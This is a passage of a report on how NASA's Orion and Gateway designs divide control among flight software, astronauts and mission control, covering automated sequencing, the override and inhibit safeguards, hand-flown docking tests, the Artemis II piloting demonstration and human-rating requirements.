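Orion's software moves the spacecraft from one event to the next on a master timeline, while the crew and the ground watch, approve critical steps and take over if something goes wrong. Ruiz and Hart's *A Comparison between Orion Automated and Space Shuttle Rendezvous Techniques* (2010) describes this design.

The Shuttle's computers already worked through a similar sequence during ascent and entry, when people had little time to do it. In orbit, however, astronauts set many of the software modes and hardware switches by hand, following printed procedures and spoken instructions from the ground. Orion's designers wanted to extend the automatic sequence to the whole flight.

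### Phases, segments, activities and modes

The timeline has four layers.

| Layer | What it is | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Phase | A large part of the mission | Ascent; rendezvous and docking |
| Segment | A step within a phase | First-stage ascent; a coast; a burn |
| Activity | A job for the guidance, navigation and control software | Turning the capsule; firing an engine |
| Mode | A setting for one part of that software | Navigating relative to a target; idle |

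Most of a lunar flight uses only a few of these pieces. Gay, Dannemiller and colleagues explain in *Historical Retrospective on Orion GNC Design* that between the burn that sends Orion to the Moon and its return to the atmosphere, the software repeats three segments: coasting, preparing for a burn, and burning. For each burn, the software turns the capsule, prepares the engine and fires it. Each step starts at a set time or when the spacecraft reaches a certain state.

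Engineers store the sequence as data, so they can rearrange the steps without rewriting the program that runs them. This should help Orion avoid a problem on the space station, where operators disabled automated functions that were too costly to modify.

The software can also switch to a different plan when something goes wrong. For example, if the docking mechanism fails to catch the other spacecraft, Orion can begin a separate sequence for backing away. It rejoins the normal plan only when the crew or the ground commands it to. The computer can therefore abandon an approach but not resume it on its own, which makes sense because backing away unnecessarily is usually safer than resuming an approach by mistake. *Orion GN&C Sequencing for Off-Nominal Rendezvous, Proximity Operations, and Docking* (Abell, Schulte and colleagues, 2021) describes nine contingency strategies, all built from the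 same four layers, for docking with Gateway, a small station that NASA planned to put in orbit around the Moon.

### From a Shuttle rendezvous to an Orion rendezvous

A Shuttle took about three days to reach the space station after entering orbit. Ruiz and Hart divide the trip into three stages and explain how Orion would fly each one.

| Stage | Task | Shuttle | Orion, as designed in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
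| Far from the station | Finding the position | The ground tracks the Shuttle by radar and sends up the result | Software uses GPS on board |
| | Planning burns | The ground calculates them and sends them up | Software calculates them on board |
| | Carrying out burns | The crew turns the Shuttle and configures the engines; the computer runs the burn | Software switches itself between coasting and burning |
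| Within sensor range | Navigating | The crew sets up the software to use sensor data, then checks the data | Software on the timeline starts many of the steps that crews once entered by hand |
| | Planning burns | The crew starts the calculation by hand, following a printed timeline | Software starts the calculation, but typically waits for the crew's approval before the burn |
| Final approach | Steering | The commander flies by hand while the computer keeps the Shuttle pointed correctly | Software flies the approach; the crew watches and can override it |

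Far from the station, the Shuttle made only about two burns a day. Automation there would mainly relieve the crew and the ground of routine work. It would also make Orion more autonomous, because the spacecraft would no longer rely on the ground to find its position or calculate its burns.

Closer to the station, the crew had much more to do. Four astronauts typically shared the work, and if something malfunctioned, they had to fit extra procedures into the printed timeline. On the final approach, the commander flew, a second astronaut managed the laptop displays, a third read out procedures, and a fourth aimed a handheld laser at the station as a backup for measuring distance and speed.

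Ruiz and Hart call this last stage autonomous because the crew no longer depended much on the ground, but it was not very automated and took months of training. Orion could therefore gain little autonomy here but a lot of automation. It needed that automation because the design put only two astronauts on the flight deck, both in full suits and with little room to move. Two people could not do the Shuttle crew's four jobs in the same way.

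### Three ways to hold the software back

NASA planned to adopt the automation gradually, with three kinds of safeguard, because it was such a large change from the Shuttle. Ruiz and Hart do not rate these safeguards on NASA's eight-level scales, so the Act levels below are this report's own comparison.

| Safeguard | How it works | Nearest Act level | Where the comparison breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
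| Authority to proceed | The software pauses before a critical event until the crew or ground approves | 3 | The pause applies to selected events, not to everything the function does |
| Manual down mode | People leave the automatic sequence and command the steps themselves, or fly by hand | 2 | Until someone uses it, it is closer to the power to override at Act 6 |
| Functional inhibit | People block an automated function until someone enables it again | 4 | People can block the function long in advance, with no countdown |

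Authority to proceed is the closest match. As at Act 3, nothing happens if nobody responds. This default is safe when a burn can wait, but most rendezvous burns can wait only a few minutes. On an uncrewed flight, the ground would have to approve, or engineers would have to remove the pause.

Manual down modes let the crew take over from the software to different degrees. An astronaut could tell the software to begin the next segment and let it do the rest, enter a new attitude for the computer to turn to, or turn the capsule with a hand controller. Most people would call only the last of these flying by hand. Engineers also use "downmode" for a change to backup engines during a burn, which is unrelated to who is in control.

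An inhibit resembles a veto because the computer goes ahead unless a person has stopped it. Once the inhibit is in place, people must do the job themselves or leave it undone, which is closer to Act 1. On Artemis I, Orion's uncrewed flight around the Moon in 2022, NASA inhibited automatic aborts during the climb to orbit and left Mission Control to order any abort, according to Gay and colleagues. For Artemis II, the first flight with a crew, NASA planned to enable automatic aborts and to let the crew or the ground start one too. This change would raise the function's level between flights and bring Orion close to the arrangement that the 2003 tool suggested for a space plane's escape from the launch pad.

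The safeguards let NASA change the level of automation after it has built the spacecraft. *The Orion GN&C data-driven flight software architecture for automated sequencing* (Odegard, King and Hart, 2010) likewise describes automation that can evolve. But engineers have to test every arrangement they allow, and crews have to know which one is in use.

### Getting home without the ground

Gay and colleagues attribute much of Orion's autonomy and automation to the requirement that it be able to bring a crew home even if the ground can't track the capsule, send it commands or contact it in any other way.

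To find its position, the spacecraft photographs the Earth or the Moon. The center of the disk in the image gives the direction, and its apparent width gives the distance:

distance from the center of the body = radius of the body ÷ sine of half its apparent width

For instance, the Earth has a radius of about 6,378 kilometers, so if it looks 2 degrees wide, it is about 365,000 kilometers away. Orion's software does the whole job, whereas Apollo astronauts took related measurements by hand with a sextant.

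Engineers could not fully certify this system on the ground, so they had to wait until it had worked on the outbound leg of Artemis I. If the uncrewed capsule had permanently lost contact before then, its software would have had to dispose of it safely instead of bringing it home. The flight gave the software a record of use, which Freed and colleagues thought NASA's caution usually prevented.

The ground and the onboard software share the work of planning burns. Before a burn, the ground uses a trajectory program to prepare a route, which it stores on the spacecraft as a series of points. That program is too demanding for Orion's computers, so the onboard software adjusts the stored route. It calculates the changes in speed needed to get from each point to the next, then moves the points to reduce those changes and meet limits such as the angle at which Orion enters the atmosphere. It repeats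 these two steps until the points settle. If they don't settle, it uses the targets already stored in the plan.

Ground controllers can replace Orion's plan while they have radio contact, but the spacecraft can continue without that contact. *Advances in Orion's On-Orbit Guidance and Targeting System Architecture* describes onboard guidance and targeting for every burn in orbit, including the one that starts the trip home. Odegard, Goodman and colleagues write in *Orion Burn Management, Nominal and Response to Failures* that crews and controllers can override a burn, and that the software responds automatically to certain failures.

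Some work remains manual even in this highly automated system. If a navigation sensor fails or behaves oddly, the crew or the ground has to command the more complicated changes to how the remaining sensors work together. After a permanent loss of communication, the crew would have to do this alone.

### Testing whether astronauts can dock by hand

Although Orion could dock automatically, Stephens, Vos and colleagues, in *Orion Handling Qualities During ISS Proximity Operations and Docking*, expected astronauts to fly the first dockings with the space station by hand. NASA also required crews to be able to take manual control, so engineers needed to know whether the capsule was easy enough to fly.

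The team started with about 100 tasks that a crew might do by hand on a trip to the station and back, and narrowed them to 11 it considered essential. It then tested two parts of the approach in a simulator at the Johnson Space Center. Fifteen experienced astronauts, 11 of them military test pilots, rated the capsule on the Cooper-Harper scale. NASA wanted ratings from 1 to 3, which are considered satisfactory.

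The docking test, in the summer of 2008, began 20 feet from the station. Pilots aimed to make contact within an inch of the center of the docking port, at 0.1 feet per second, give or take 0.01. They started slightly off course to make the task harder. In one version the station was steady, and in the other it swayed by up to a degree in each direction. The second test, in 2010, began about 300 feet away. Pilots had to bring the capsule onto the line leading to the docking port and hold it almost still.

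| Test | Pilots | Ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Docking with a steady station | 10 | Nine ratings of 2 or better, one of 4 |
| Docking with a moving station | The same 10 | Nine ratings of 3 or better, one of 5 |
| Reaching the docking line and holding position | 5 | All 3 or better |

Every run met the stricter of the two performance targets, and pilots reported a low workload. One pilot gave both of the poorer ratings. In the second case, the station changed direction just before contact and forced a last-moment correction, so the rating was partly due to the station's motion.

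In their comments, pilots described problems that the ratings did not show. Some found each thruster push too strong for docking with a moving station. In the 2010 test, several moved the hand controller in the opposite direction to the one they intended, and some said working out the right direction added to their workload. They still met the target every time, but such a mistake could matter more in an emergency.

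These are good results for manual flying in calm conditions. The pilots wore office clothes instead of suits, gloves and helmets, had unlimited time to practice, and got perfect navigation data from the simulator. In both tests, the computer kept the capsule pointed in the right direction, so the pilots controlled only its movement forward, sideways, and up or down.

Each pilot was already in control when the run began, so the tests did not cover a person taking over from failing software. In a real takeover, an astronaut who had been watching the computer fly would first have to notice the problem and work out how the capsule was moving. The ratings therefore support using manual control as a planned way to dock, but they are weaker evidence that it would work as an emergency backup. They also do not compare manual with automatic docking, so they cannot show which should be the normal method.

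### What Victor Glover flew on Artemis II

Astronauts flew Orion by hand in space for the first time on April 1, 2026, a few hours after the launch of Artemis II. Astronomy's *Artemis Orion spacecraft passes docking demo with flying colors* (2026) describes the test, which lasted about 70 minutes. The crew used the rocket's discarded upper stage as a target and did not dock with it.

| Step | Who did it |
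|---|---|
| Giving permission to start | Mission Control |
| Turning the capsule around to face the upper stage | Software |
| Approaching a docking target inside the top of the stage, from about 300 feet | Victor Glover, the pilot, by hand |
| Checking how the capsule handled at about 30 feet | Glover and the crew |
| Backing off and repeating the exercise with a target on the side of the stage | Glover, by hand |
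| Firing the thrusters to leave the area | Software |

The test used only Orion's own sensors and thrusters. Control passed from software to pilot and back at planned points, much as the design allowed.

The published results are mostly Glover's spoken impressions. He found the capsule precise and quick to respond, with well-balanced movement in each direction. It pitched and yawed quickly but rolled very slowly. The simulator pilots had left this turning to the computer. Glover also found the real flight quieter than the simulator. Astronomy reports no Cooper-Harper ratings, position errors or propellant use, so the flight cannot be compared directly with the earlier tests. The mission's commander, Reid Wiseman, later said that Orion had "handled incredibly well" (David, 2026, *Artemis II pilot thanks NASA for letting him fly Orion by hand*).

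Neither account describes an anomaly in the division of work. Nobody had to take over from the software unexpectedly, and the software did not have to intervene to help the pilot. The hand-flying demonstration succeeded, but like the simulator tests, it did not include an unplanned takeover.

The crew faced an unexpected decision at another point in the mission, when a warning of a suspected cabin leak came 15 minutes before a crucial engine burn. Glover thought that getting the warning five minutes later could have changed everything, as Dobrijevic (2026) reports in *'Cabin leak suspected'*. As in the invented debris example, whether a burn needs approval or only allows a veto matters most when the crew is distracted like this.

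### The plan for Artemis III

Artemis III should be Orion's first real docking. Lockheed Martin's *Docking Orion* (2025) described the mission as a Moon landing, but NASA changed it to a docking test in February 2026, according to Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026). NASA (2026) now plans to send four astronauts to low Earth orbit in 2027. They are to practice with test versions of two commercial lunar landers, SpaceX's Starship and Blue Origin's Mark 2, which engineers discuss in NASA's podcast episode *Artemis III* (2026). NASA is aiming for mid-2027 but had not announced a firm launch date by late October, according to Wall's *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight* (2026).

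Lockheed Martin, which builds Orion, describes docking as an automated process. A lidar, which measures distance with laser light, tracks reflectors on the other spacecraft, and software uses the measurements to control the thrusters. The astronauts watch and can take over. Engineers tested the lidar outdoors by flying drones carrying reflectors toward it, from more than a kilometer away to as close as 10 meters. They tested the last part of the approach indoors, with a robot on a 180-foot track.

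This differs from the division of work that Stephens and colleagues expected for the first station dockings, in which a pilot would fly the final approach. Lockheed Martin's account is much more recent, but it describes what the system can do and predates NASA's redesign of the mission, so it does not settle how much of the first approach the crew will fly. The docking will resemble Act 6 if the software flies to contact unless someone intervenes, but any steps where it stops for approval will be closer to Act 3.

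### Did these choices come from FLOAAT?

No known public document traces Orion's timeline, safeguards or docking arrangements to FLOAAT, though the documents do show a shared author and similar thinking.

Hart is the shared author. After the 2005 study, he co-wrote papers on Orion's architecture in 2008 and 2010, and the comparison with the Shuttle. Stephens and colleagues also thank him for helping to plan and coordinate the piloting tests. He could easily have carried ideas from one project to the other. But Ruiz and Hart do not mention FLOAAT, although Hart had every reason to know about it.

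The similarity in thinking is clearest in Orion's pauses and inhibits, safeguards that allow the gradual increase in automation that Hart recommended in his thesis. Later engineers also wrote down who does what, as the 2005 study had. *GN&C Sequencing for Orion Rendezvous, Proximity Operations, and Docking* describes requirements that specify which functions should run automatically and which need action from the crew or the ground. This division is simpler than eight levels of automation and five of autonomy, and engineers could have reached it without a questionnaire.

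The software's history suggests a more practical origin. Gay joined the Orion project in November 2005, three months after the FLOAAT study's final report, and spent the first three months writing a prototype of the program that runs the sequence. Gay and colleagues explain that its layers let separate teams develop and test flight software quickly in a simulation. Engineers modeled the final version on this prototype.

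FLOAAT may still have influenced where NASA put the pauses, or which functions it expected people to inhibit on early flights. Showing this would require a record linking a FLOAAT score to a particular Orion requirement, and then to the software that flew.

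## What do NASA's human-rating rules require of crew, ground and software?

NASA's human-rating rules require a spacecraft to be designed so that the crew, the ground and the software can each do certain jobs, especially when the others can't. The rules mostly don't assign jobs to any of the three.

Human rating is NASA's certification that a space system is acceptably safe to carry people. NASA bases it on three principles. The whole system must be able to fly its missions safely, its design must let people contribute to safety and success, and it must give the crew a way to recover from dangerous situations. The second principle is why the safety rules deal so much with who controls the spacecraft.

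### Which rules apply to which spacecraft

Orion's engineers follow a certification procedure, NPR 8705.2, and a technical standard, NASA-STD-8719.29. The latest revision of the procedure, NASA's *Human-Rating Requirements for Space Systems* (2017), has a printed expiration date of July 2022, but the standards catalogue GlobalSpec still listed it as current in 2026. The standard contains the technical requirements, which NASA (2023) moved out of the procedure without changing them. NASA left many of its experts' comments for a later revision, which should align the standard with NASA's Moon and Mars plans and commercial partnerships.

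A third document, HEOMD-003, covers landers, habitats and other crewed systems beyond low Earth orbit. NASA may buy these systems or obtain them from partners, so it may not control their design. Revision B, the latest known version, took effect in May 2024 (Bayt, 2024, *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards*).

| Document | Contents | Main use | Who grants certification |
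|---|---|---|---|
| NPR 8705.2C | Certification process | NASA's crewed systems, including Orion and its rocket | NASA Administrator |
| NASA-STD-8719.29 | Technical requirements | The same systems | The same |
| HEOMD-003, Revision B | Both | Other crewed systems beyond low Earth orbit | NASA Associate Administrator |

Certification covers a design and a class of missions. Before each flight, managers check that the spacecraft and flight plan stay within the certification. Programs can ask for waivers. For deep-space systems, the head of NASA's exploration directorate must endorse a waiver of any control requirement, and the agency's chiefs of safety, engineering and medicine and the director of the Johnson Space Center must agree.

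Both sets of technical requirements distinguish automation from autonomy, as Hart did, and their definition of "autonomous" excludes help from any system on Earth. NASA used the term less consistently when it began the Crew Exploration Vehicle. In SpaceRef's *Glossary* (2005), a copy of definitions from NASA's request for proposals, "autonomous operations" also means operating without commands from Earth, but in requirements the term assumes that the crew on board takes part. Revision B uses the clumsy term "autonomous-from-Earth", which is harder to misread.

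### Flying by hand

The crew must be able to control the spacecraft's flight path and attitude (the direction it points) by hand. NASA considers this fundamental to survival. At a minimum, astronauts must be able to bypass the automated guidance and command the flight control system directly, so that they can fly any path the system is capable of. An astronaut who could only choose from options the guidance software offers, as at Decide 6, would not have manual control in NASA's sense. The most robust design gives the crew an independent flight control system that bypasses failures in the main one.

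The main exception to the manual control requirement is the climb through the atmosphere, roughly the first 100,000 feet. The rocket has to stay on a narrow path there to avoid excessive loads and heating, and the crew usually knows that path only from the guidance software. Manual control has no benefit if astronauts can only copy the computer's instructions. The requirement also doesn't apply when there is nothing to control, such as when a capsule is hanging under its parachutes.

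NASA also requires the spacecraft to be easy to fly. When no failure has degraded the controls, it must receive a Cooper-Harper rating of 1 to 3, the target in Orion's simulator tests. A poorer rating may be acceptable after such a failure or for an inherently difficult task. Pilots need displays, instruments or windows that show what the spacecraft is doing, and engineers have to check these in a cockpit.

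### Overriding the software

Under a general requirement, the crew must be able to monitor, operate and control the spacecraft's systems wherever this is necessary for the mission or would prevent a catastrophe or an abort. The crew must also be able to override "higher-level" automation, such as software that starts an abort or changes the spacecraft's mode. NASA expected programs to derive this second requirement from the general one, but made it explicit because software at that level is so critical.

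Astronauts probably couldn't work the individual valves that feed propellant to an engine, but they could use a "higher-level" control, such as a throttle that moves all the valves together. NASA lets each system's designers decide how much control to provide over each function.

The only exception to the override requirement is when switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe. The program manager and NASA's independent technical authorities decide how to implement the requirement. If they interpret the exception broadly, they could remove the override for the fastest-moving events.

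Several parties can have authority over the same function, as they do with launch aborts. The spacecraft must monitor its rocket and start an abort automatically if it detects an impending catastrophic failure, because people may not have time to respond. The crew and the ground must each be able to start an abort, since they will probably have more data than the automatic system. The crew must also be able to prevent an automatic abort, subject to the same exception. No single level on the Act scale covers all of this. Act 6 is closest to the automatic part, but an abort that the crew orders before the software detects a problem is nearer to Act 3.

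### Keeping the crew alive without Earth

NASA requires a crewed spacecraft to be able to perform, without help from Earth, any function whose loss would be catastrophic, because survival should not depend on a radio link. The crew must also be able to abandon a mission and return home without Earth's help, whether they are in Earth orbit, on the way to the Moon, in lunar orbit or descending to the lunar surface.

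These requirements allow the crew to do the work, but *HR-39*, an entry in NASA's software engineering handbook, interprets the first requirement more strictly. It advises developers to build systems that can reach a safe state without help from the ground or the crew, in case the astronauts are absent or incapacitated. In FLOAAT's terms, the standard requires high autonomy but does not specify a level of automation, while the handbook calls for high levels of both.

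The standard's wording favors the less strict reading. It defines "autonomous" only in relation to Earth, and where NASA wants software to act without people, as in a launch abort, it uses the word "automatically". But a software team that followed the handbook would build much more automation than it needs to meet the requirement.

NASA's *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (2021), Revision A of the deep-space rules, relaxed the autonomy requirement for some slow hazards. If a hazard takes a long time to become dangerous and a return vehicle is present, the spacecraft may not need to control it without help from Earth, because the crew can leave. For example, if a lunar habitat's cooling system were failing over several days and the astronauts could reach a working spacecraft, the habitat might depend on flight controllers for the repair. The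 older wording, which NASA kept in its 2023 standard, doesn't have this exemption.

The revision log describes the change as a clarification to support the "Sustaining Phase" of Artemis, NASA's lunar program. The only justification it gives is that the crew can go home safely. Presumably NASA also wanted to avoid paying to make every habitat able to handle problems without Earth's help when the astronauts could leave instead. The exemption still protects the crew, but a radio failure at the wrong time could end the mission early.

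Revision A also described independence from all "external systems", such as mission control. In Revision B, Bayt limits the firm requirement to independence from Earth and makes independence from all external control a goal. A lander that relied on another spacecraft near the Moon for a vital function would have conflicted with Revision A's explanation, but might satisfy Revision B. Revision B is stricter about emergencies because it explicitly includes functions that support contingencies and aborts. It sets a goal of covering all such cases, although each program decides how many it will cover.

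### Controlling a spacecraft with nobody aboard

People must also be able to monitor and control a crewed system remotely when the mission needs it or when doing so would prevent a catastrophe or an abort. The same conditions apply to control on board. NASA expects mission control to do most of this remote work, because astronauts will sometimes be unavailable or will have moved to another vehicle. In some cases, astronauts who have moved could control the empty vehicle from their new location. The requirement calls for only enough radio contact to meet those conditions, not continuous contact.

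When an uncrewed spacecraft comes close to a crewed one, the astronauts must be able to monitor, operate and control the uncrewed craft under the same conditions. If the uncrewed craft is the one maneuvering, they must be able to follow its trajectory and at least tell it to stop, continue or back away. These commands give the crew much less control than a pilot has. The requirement doesn't specify whether the uncrewed craft should pause for approval or keep approaching unless someone intervenes.

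Under Revision B, the crew must keep this control after docking until the joined vehicles are under stable control, and must have it again when the vehicles separate. Two crewed spacecraft flying close together must have a voice link that does not pass through mission control or a relay satellite. Astronauts on the Moon must be able to watch an uncrewed lander descend toward their area and send it any commands needed to prevent a catastrophe.

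### Planning for mistakes by people and software

The spacecraft must generally survive any single failure without a catastrophe. Engineers can obtain exemptions for parts such as the main structure, which rely on large safety margins because a backup is impractical. The spacecraft must also tolerate at least one accidental action by an operator, including a flight controller on the ground, even if a system has already failed.

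Bayt accepts that engineers can rarely prove that complex software will never behave dangerously, so the spacecraft also needs a way to limit the harm software can do. The worst case is a flaw that every computer shares. If they all run the same program, the same unexpected condition can make them all fail together, so backups would not help.

For software failures, Bayt prefers a backup that works differently, possibly with different software. A second option is to restart or repair the software before the failure becomes catastrophic, though some parts of a flight may leave too little time for a restart. If neither option is practical, the program can ask to accept the risk, but it has to explain why.

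The human-rating rules require protection against failures by both software and crew, even when the software is well trusted and the crew is well trained. In the 2003 tool, by contrast, trust could justify a high level of automation.

### Showing status and letting people intervene

NASA-STD-3001, the agency's standard for crew health and human factors, has its own requirements for automation. NASA (2026) approved the latest edition of the volume that contains them in July. NASA lists several of them as necessary for human rating. They cover:

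- showing the status of an automated system
- overriding automation and robots or shutting them down
- recovering when automation fails
- providing a safe mode
- making computer advice clear and notifying users of its limitations

The same list includes the crew's mental workload and awareness of the situation. Programs can adjust the requirements, but NASA's *1.0 Scope* requires the agency's health and medical authority to formally approve the changes.

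The human factors standard of the FAA, the US aviation regulator, gives more detail. NASA cites an edition of it in its 2023 technical requirements. Under the standard, an automated system must keep its user informed of its mode, intent, function and output. It must also report its own failures, allow manual override and never remove the user from command. The FAA requires this because the user is ultimately responsible for the task and automation can fail.

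These requirements conflict with the highest levels of the 2003 scales, particularly Observe 8 and Act 8. The FAA and NASA separately require that people be informed and that they be able to intervene, however much of the work the computer does. Software, like Norman's talkative first officer, could therefore have to keep people informed even when it does nearly all of a job.

### Which levels would the lunar ascent rule forbid?

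Neither NASA-STD-8719.29 nor HEOMD-003 uses numbered levels of automation or autonomy. Their control requirements use only one numerical rating scale, the Cooper-Harper scale, which inspired the 2003 tool but measures how well a spacecraft handles.

A requirement can still be compared with the Act scale. Revision B requires a spacecraft leaving the Moon to be able to complete its ascent, once started, without help from the crew or outside communication, because the forces of the ascent might temporarily incapacitate the astronauts or events might move too fast for them to respond. Bayt adds that the crew may still override the maneuver, which Revision A's explanation did not mention.

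The table interprets the function as flying the ascent after the engines have started.

| Act level | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Nobody would fly if the crew were incapacitated |
| 2 | Possibly | The computer's backup would have to take over by itself and finish the ascent |
| 3 | No | The computer would stop and wait for approval |
| 4 and 5 | Yes | The computer continues if nobody responds, provided that the wait for a veto is short enough |
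| 6 and 7 | Yes | The computer acts by itself and the crew can override it |
| 8 | Normally no | The ascent rule alone would allow it, but the crew must have an override unless taking over would be catastrophic |

The answer for level 3 would differ if the function included starting the engines. A person could approve the launch, and the software would then need no further permission.

The levels that the rule allows may not be consecutive. Level 2 could be acceptable while level 3 is not, even though level 3 is more automated, because the rule depends on what happens when people do nothing. At level 2 a suitable backup would take over, whereas at level 3 the computer would wait. A minimum level of automation would therefore be a poor substitute for the rule.

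### Required abilities or assigned levels?

The rules establish what must be possible, including when something fails, while the 2003 tool recommends who should normally do the work. A lunar lander whose pilot routinely flies the ascent could therefore meet the same requirement as one whose software always flies it, provided the first lander's software can take over.

Requiring abilities suits a safety certification better than requiring levels of autonomy. Engineers can test whether a spacecraft finishes its ascent with nobody touching the controls. It would be harder to test whether a level such as Act 6 was the right choice, or to impose that level on companies with very different designs. Requiring abilities also suits a spacecraft such as Orion, where NASA can use pauses, inhibits and manual modes to change who does a job from one flight to the next.

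The human-rating rules leave most of the original question unanswered. A program could meet every requirement and still give its astronauts too much to do, or so little that they are slow to notice a problem. The control requirements also don't cover the value of automation, which was the subject of half of the 2003 questionnaire.

HEOMD-003 partly makes up for this with the evidence it requires. Each program must describe how it will use the crew's abilities, analyze likely human errors in every mission phase, test the system with people, and evaluate the workload of both crew and ground. Reviewers could therefore catch a poor division of work, but the rules give them no common method for finding a better one.

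NASA could use the rules to eliminate some levels and a questionnaire to help choose among the rest. Engineers would have to answer the tool's question about override more carefully than the 2003 team apparently did, because NASA's specific override requirement covers only higher-level automation. Many of the Observe functions that seem to have stayed at level 4 because of that question might need a clear status display and a way to call up the data, rather than a person watching all of it.

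## How does NASA plan for spacecraft that must run without mission control?

NASA's plans transfer mission control's work to either software or the crew. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview of experiments by a NASA team, Frank (2019) calls these approaches "vehicle system management" and "crew autonomy." Both reduce a spacecraft's dependence on the ground, which FLOAAT's five-level scale measures, but only the software approach necessarily makes the spacecraft more automated. An empty spacecraft needs software. When astronauts are aboard, NASA can give the work to either, although a crew of four cannot do everything that a control center does.

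### Signal delay and lost contact

Radio signals travel at the speed of light, so distance sets the shortest possible delay:

one-way delay = distance ÷ 300,000 kilometers per second

A radio signal takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, about 384,000 kilometers away, and can take about 22 minutes to reach Mars, which can be 401 million kilometers away. Wu and Vera (2019) use the same range of delays in *Supporting Crew Autonomy in Deep Space Exploration*. A question and its answer take at least twice as long, and NASA's equipment adds to the wait. In *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions*, Parisi, Panontin and colleagues (2023) expect round trips of 5 to 14 seconds for Artemis crews on the Moon, compared with 3 seconds on Apollo, because of longer delays in the antenna network.

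Parisi and colleagues studied emergencies from Apollo and the space station and estimated what mission control could no longer do as the communication delay grew.

| Round-trip delay | Work that the crew would have to take over |
|---|---|
| Near zero (space station) | Little; the ground commands most systems and can stop a mistake as it happens |
| About 3 seconds (Apollo) | Piloting |
| 5 to 10 seconds | Catching their own mistakes during complicated tasks |
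| 1 to 5 minutes | Some urgent decisions |
| About 10 minutes or more | All the moment-to-moment running of the spacecraft, including the response to unexpected faults |

The estimates beyond 3 seconds are judgments, since no crew has flown with such delays. But even a lunar delay might have mattered on Apollo 13. Flight controllers believed a fuel cell had 18 minutes of power left, and the normal procedure for transferring navigation data to the lunar module took about 20 minutes. They shortened the procedure while reading it to the crew, who repeated steps back and asked questions. Parisi and colleagues think this exchange might have failed with a wait of 5 to 14 seconds before each reply.

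Contact can also stop completely. Badger (2018), in *Spacecraft Dormancy Autonomy Analysis for a Crewed Martian Mission*, considers a ship that waits in orbit around Mars while its crew works on the surface. Mars would block the signal to Earth for about an hour of every two-hour orbit. When the Sun came between Earth and Mars, the ship would have little or no contact for two to three weeks.

### How long can an empty spacecraft wait for help?

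Most systems on an empty spacecraft keep running. Life support changes the most because nobody is there to use it, and some faults become less urgent for the same reason.

Badger's team compared existing systems with the demands of the Mars mission to find out what such a ship would need. One of the team's measures, "time to criticality", is the time between the first sign of a problem and serious harm to the mission if no human responds. The others cover how often people have to send expected commands, step in unexpectedly, or look at data. The table shows the team's assessment of one task, keeping the ship's computers and electronics in their current state.

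| Measure | In 2018 | Wanted for Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Time between expected commands | Weeks | Weeks |
| Time between unexpected interventions | Months | Months |
| Time between looks at the data | Minutes | Weeks |
| Time to criticality | Minutes | Months |

People rarely had to command these systems, but they watched them almost constantly. For this task, the work that has to move on board is therefore mostly observing and responding to the occasional fault. This conflicts with the 2003 tool's trust limits, which kept observing at levels where people can see all the data, because nobody on Earth can see the data from a ship behind the Sun.

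Badger's method starts from what the mission requires, whereas half of the 2003 questionnaire is about what people would trust. Badger's starting point is easier to check because engineers can measure how often controllers look at data, although experts still had to judge which values were feasible. The method doesn't specify how to close a gap. Software that responds to a fault can gain time, but so can simpler connections between systems and more robust materials. A robot that carries sensors around the cabin might cost less than putting sensors everywhere.

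### The Gateway's Vehicle System Manager

NASA intended to use Gateway, its planned station in lunar orbit, to practice running spacecraft without mission control. Badger, Strawser and Claunch, in *A Distributed Hierarchical Framework for Autonomous Spacecraft Control*, expected the station to be empty for 11 months of the year, and sometimes for up to three years. Communication with lunar orbit is fairly quick and frequent, so NASA would have imposed some of the isolation deliberately. In 2018 it planned to limit contact with the empty station to eight hours a week.

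The spacecraft's control software had several layers. Subsystems such as power and life support had their own controllers, each module had a manager that supervised these controllers, and the Vehicle System Manager supervised the module managers. Data and requests for help went up through the layers, and commands came down. Ground controllers and astronauts could command the Vehicle System Manager.

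Badger and colleagues illustrate the arrangement with the example of a tripped circuit that cuts power to the instrument monitoring the cabin air. The power controller detects the trip and reports it to the module's manager. The life support controller detects only that the instrument has stopped working, which could mean a broken instrument or a loss of power, so it reports the problem too. With both reports, the module's manager can make the life support controller wait while the power controller restores the circuit. If a faulty experiment is overloading the circuit, the manager can switch the experiment off first. The problem reaches the Vehicle System Manager only if it involves another module, such as the one that generates the station's power.

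This keeps each controller fairly simple, because the life support controller, for example, doesn't need a model of the power system. But designers have to identify the connections between systems in advance. If they miss one, the manager above may fail to group related reports.

The designers grouped the Vehicle System Manager's functions into four categories:

- **Mission management and timeline execution:** planning activities and carrying them out
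- **Resource management:** sharing out supplies such as power
- **Fault management:** finding faults and responding to them
- **Vehicle control and operation:** commanding the station's systems

*Trustworthy Autonomy for Gateway Vehicle System Manager* (2023) describes how the Vehicle System Manager's role would change with the number of people available. It would advise when a crew was aboard and the ground was fully monitoring the station, and it would run the station by itself when nobody was aboard and monitoring was minimal.

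Gateway was meant to operate for up to 21 days without mission control, even after faults. That is the longest loss of contact Badger expected at Mars, and the match may be deliberate because Gateway was a rehearsal for Mars. However, *Gateway Autonomy for Enabling Deep Space Exploration* (Anderson and Badger, 2024) assigns the 21-day capability to the final version of the software. The launch version would have had full fault management but only enough planning to keep the station safe.

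Badger and colleagues based the parts of each controller on the OODA loop, as Proud and colleagues had done at the same NASA center in 2003. They cite Wikipedia for the loop and don't cite the 2003 paper. Unlike Proud and colleagues, they would keep analysis and planning always running and give an "autonomy dial" only to the parts that issue commands and take action. For example, the communications system could run itself on an empty ship but take orders from the crew during the burn into Mars orbit.

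Roughly, this fixes the Observe, Orient and Decide levels and lets the Act level vary. An arriving crew could then take control without losing the software's analysis. But it doesn't settle whose ranking of the options prevails when the crew and the software disagree.

Badger and colleagues ran two simulations. In one, a power fault disabled the air monitor, so the software paused Orion's automatic docking and switched off an experiment. It resumed the docking once the monitor recovered. In the other, a slow coolant leak made the cabin humid, which put more load on the heaters and could expose a weak battery. The team reports that the framework worked as expected both times, but gives little detail about the results.

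### Replanning a failed engine burn

In *Integrating Planning, Diagnosis, and Execution for Vehicle Systems Management* (2023), Aaseng, Do and colleagues describe a prototype Vehicle System Manager, which they tested with simulated faults that could disable Gateway's main engine before a burn. The burn would take 4 minutes with the main engine and an hour with the smaller backup engines.

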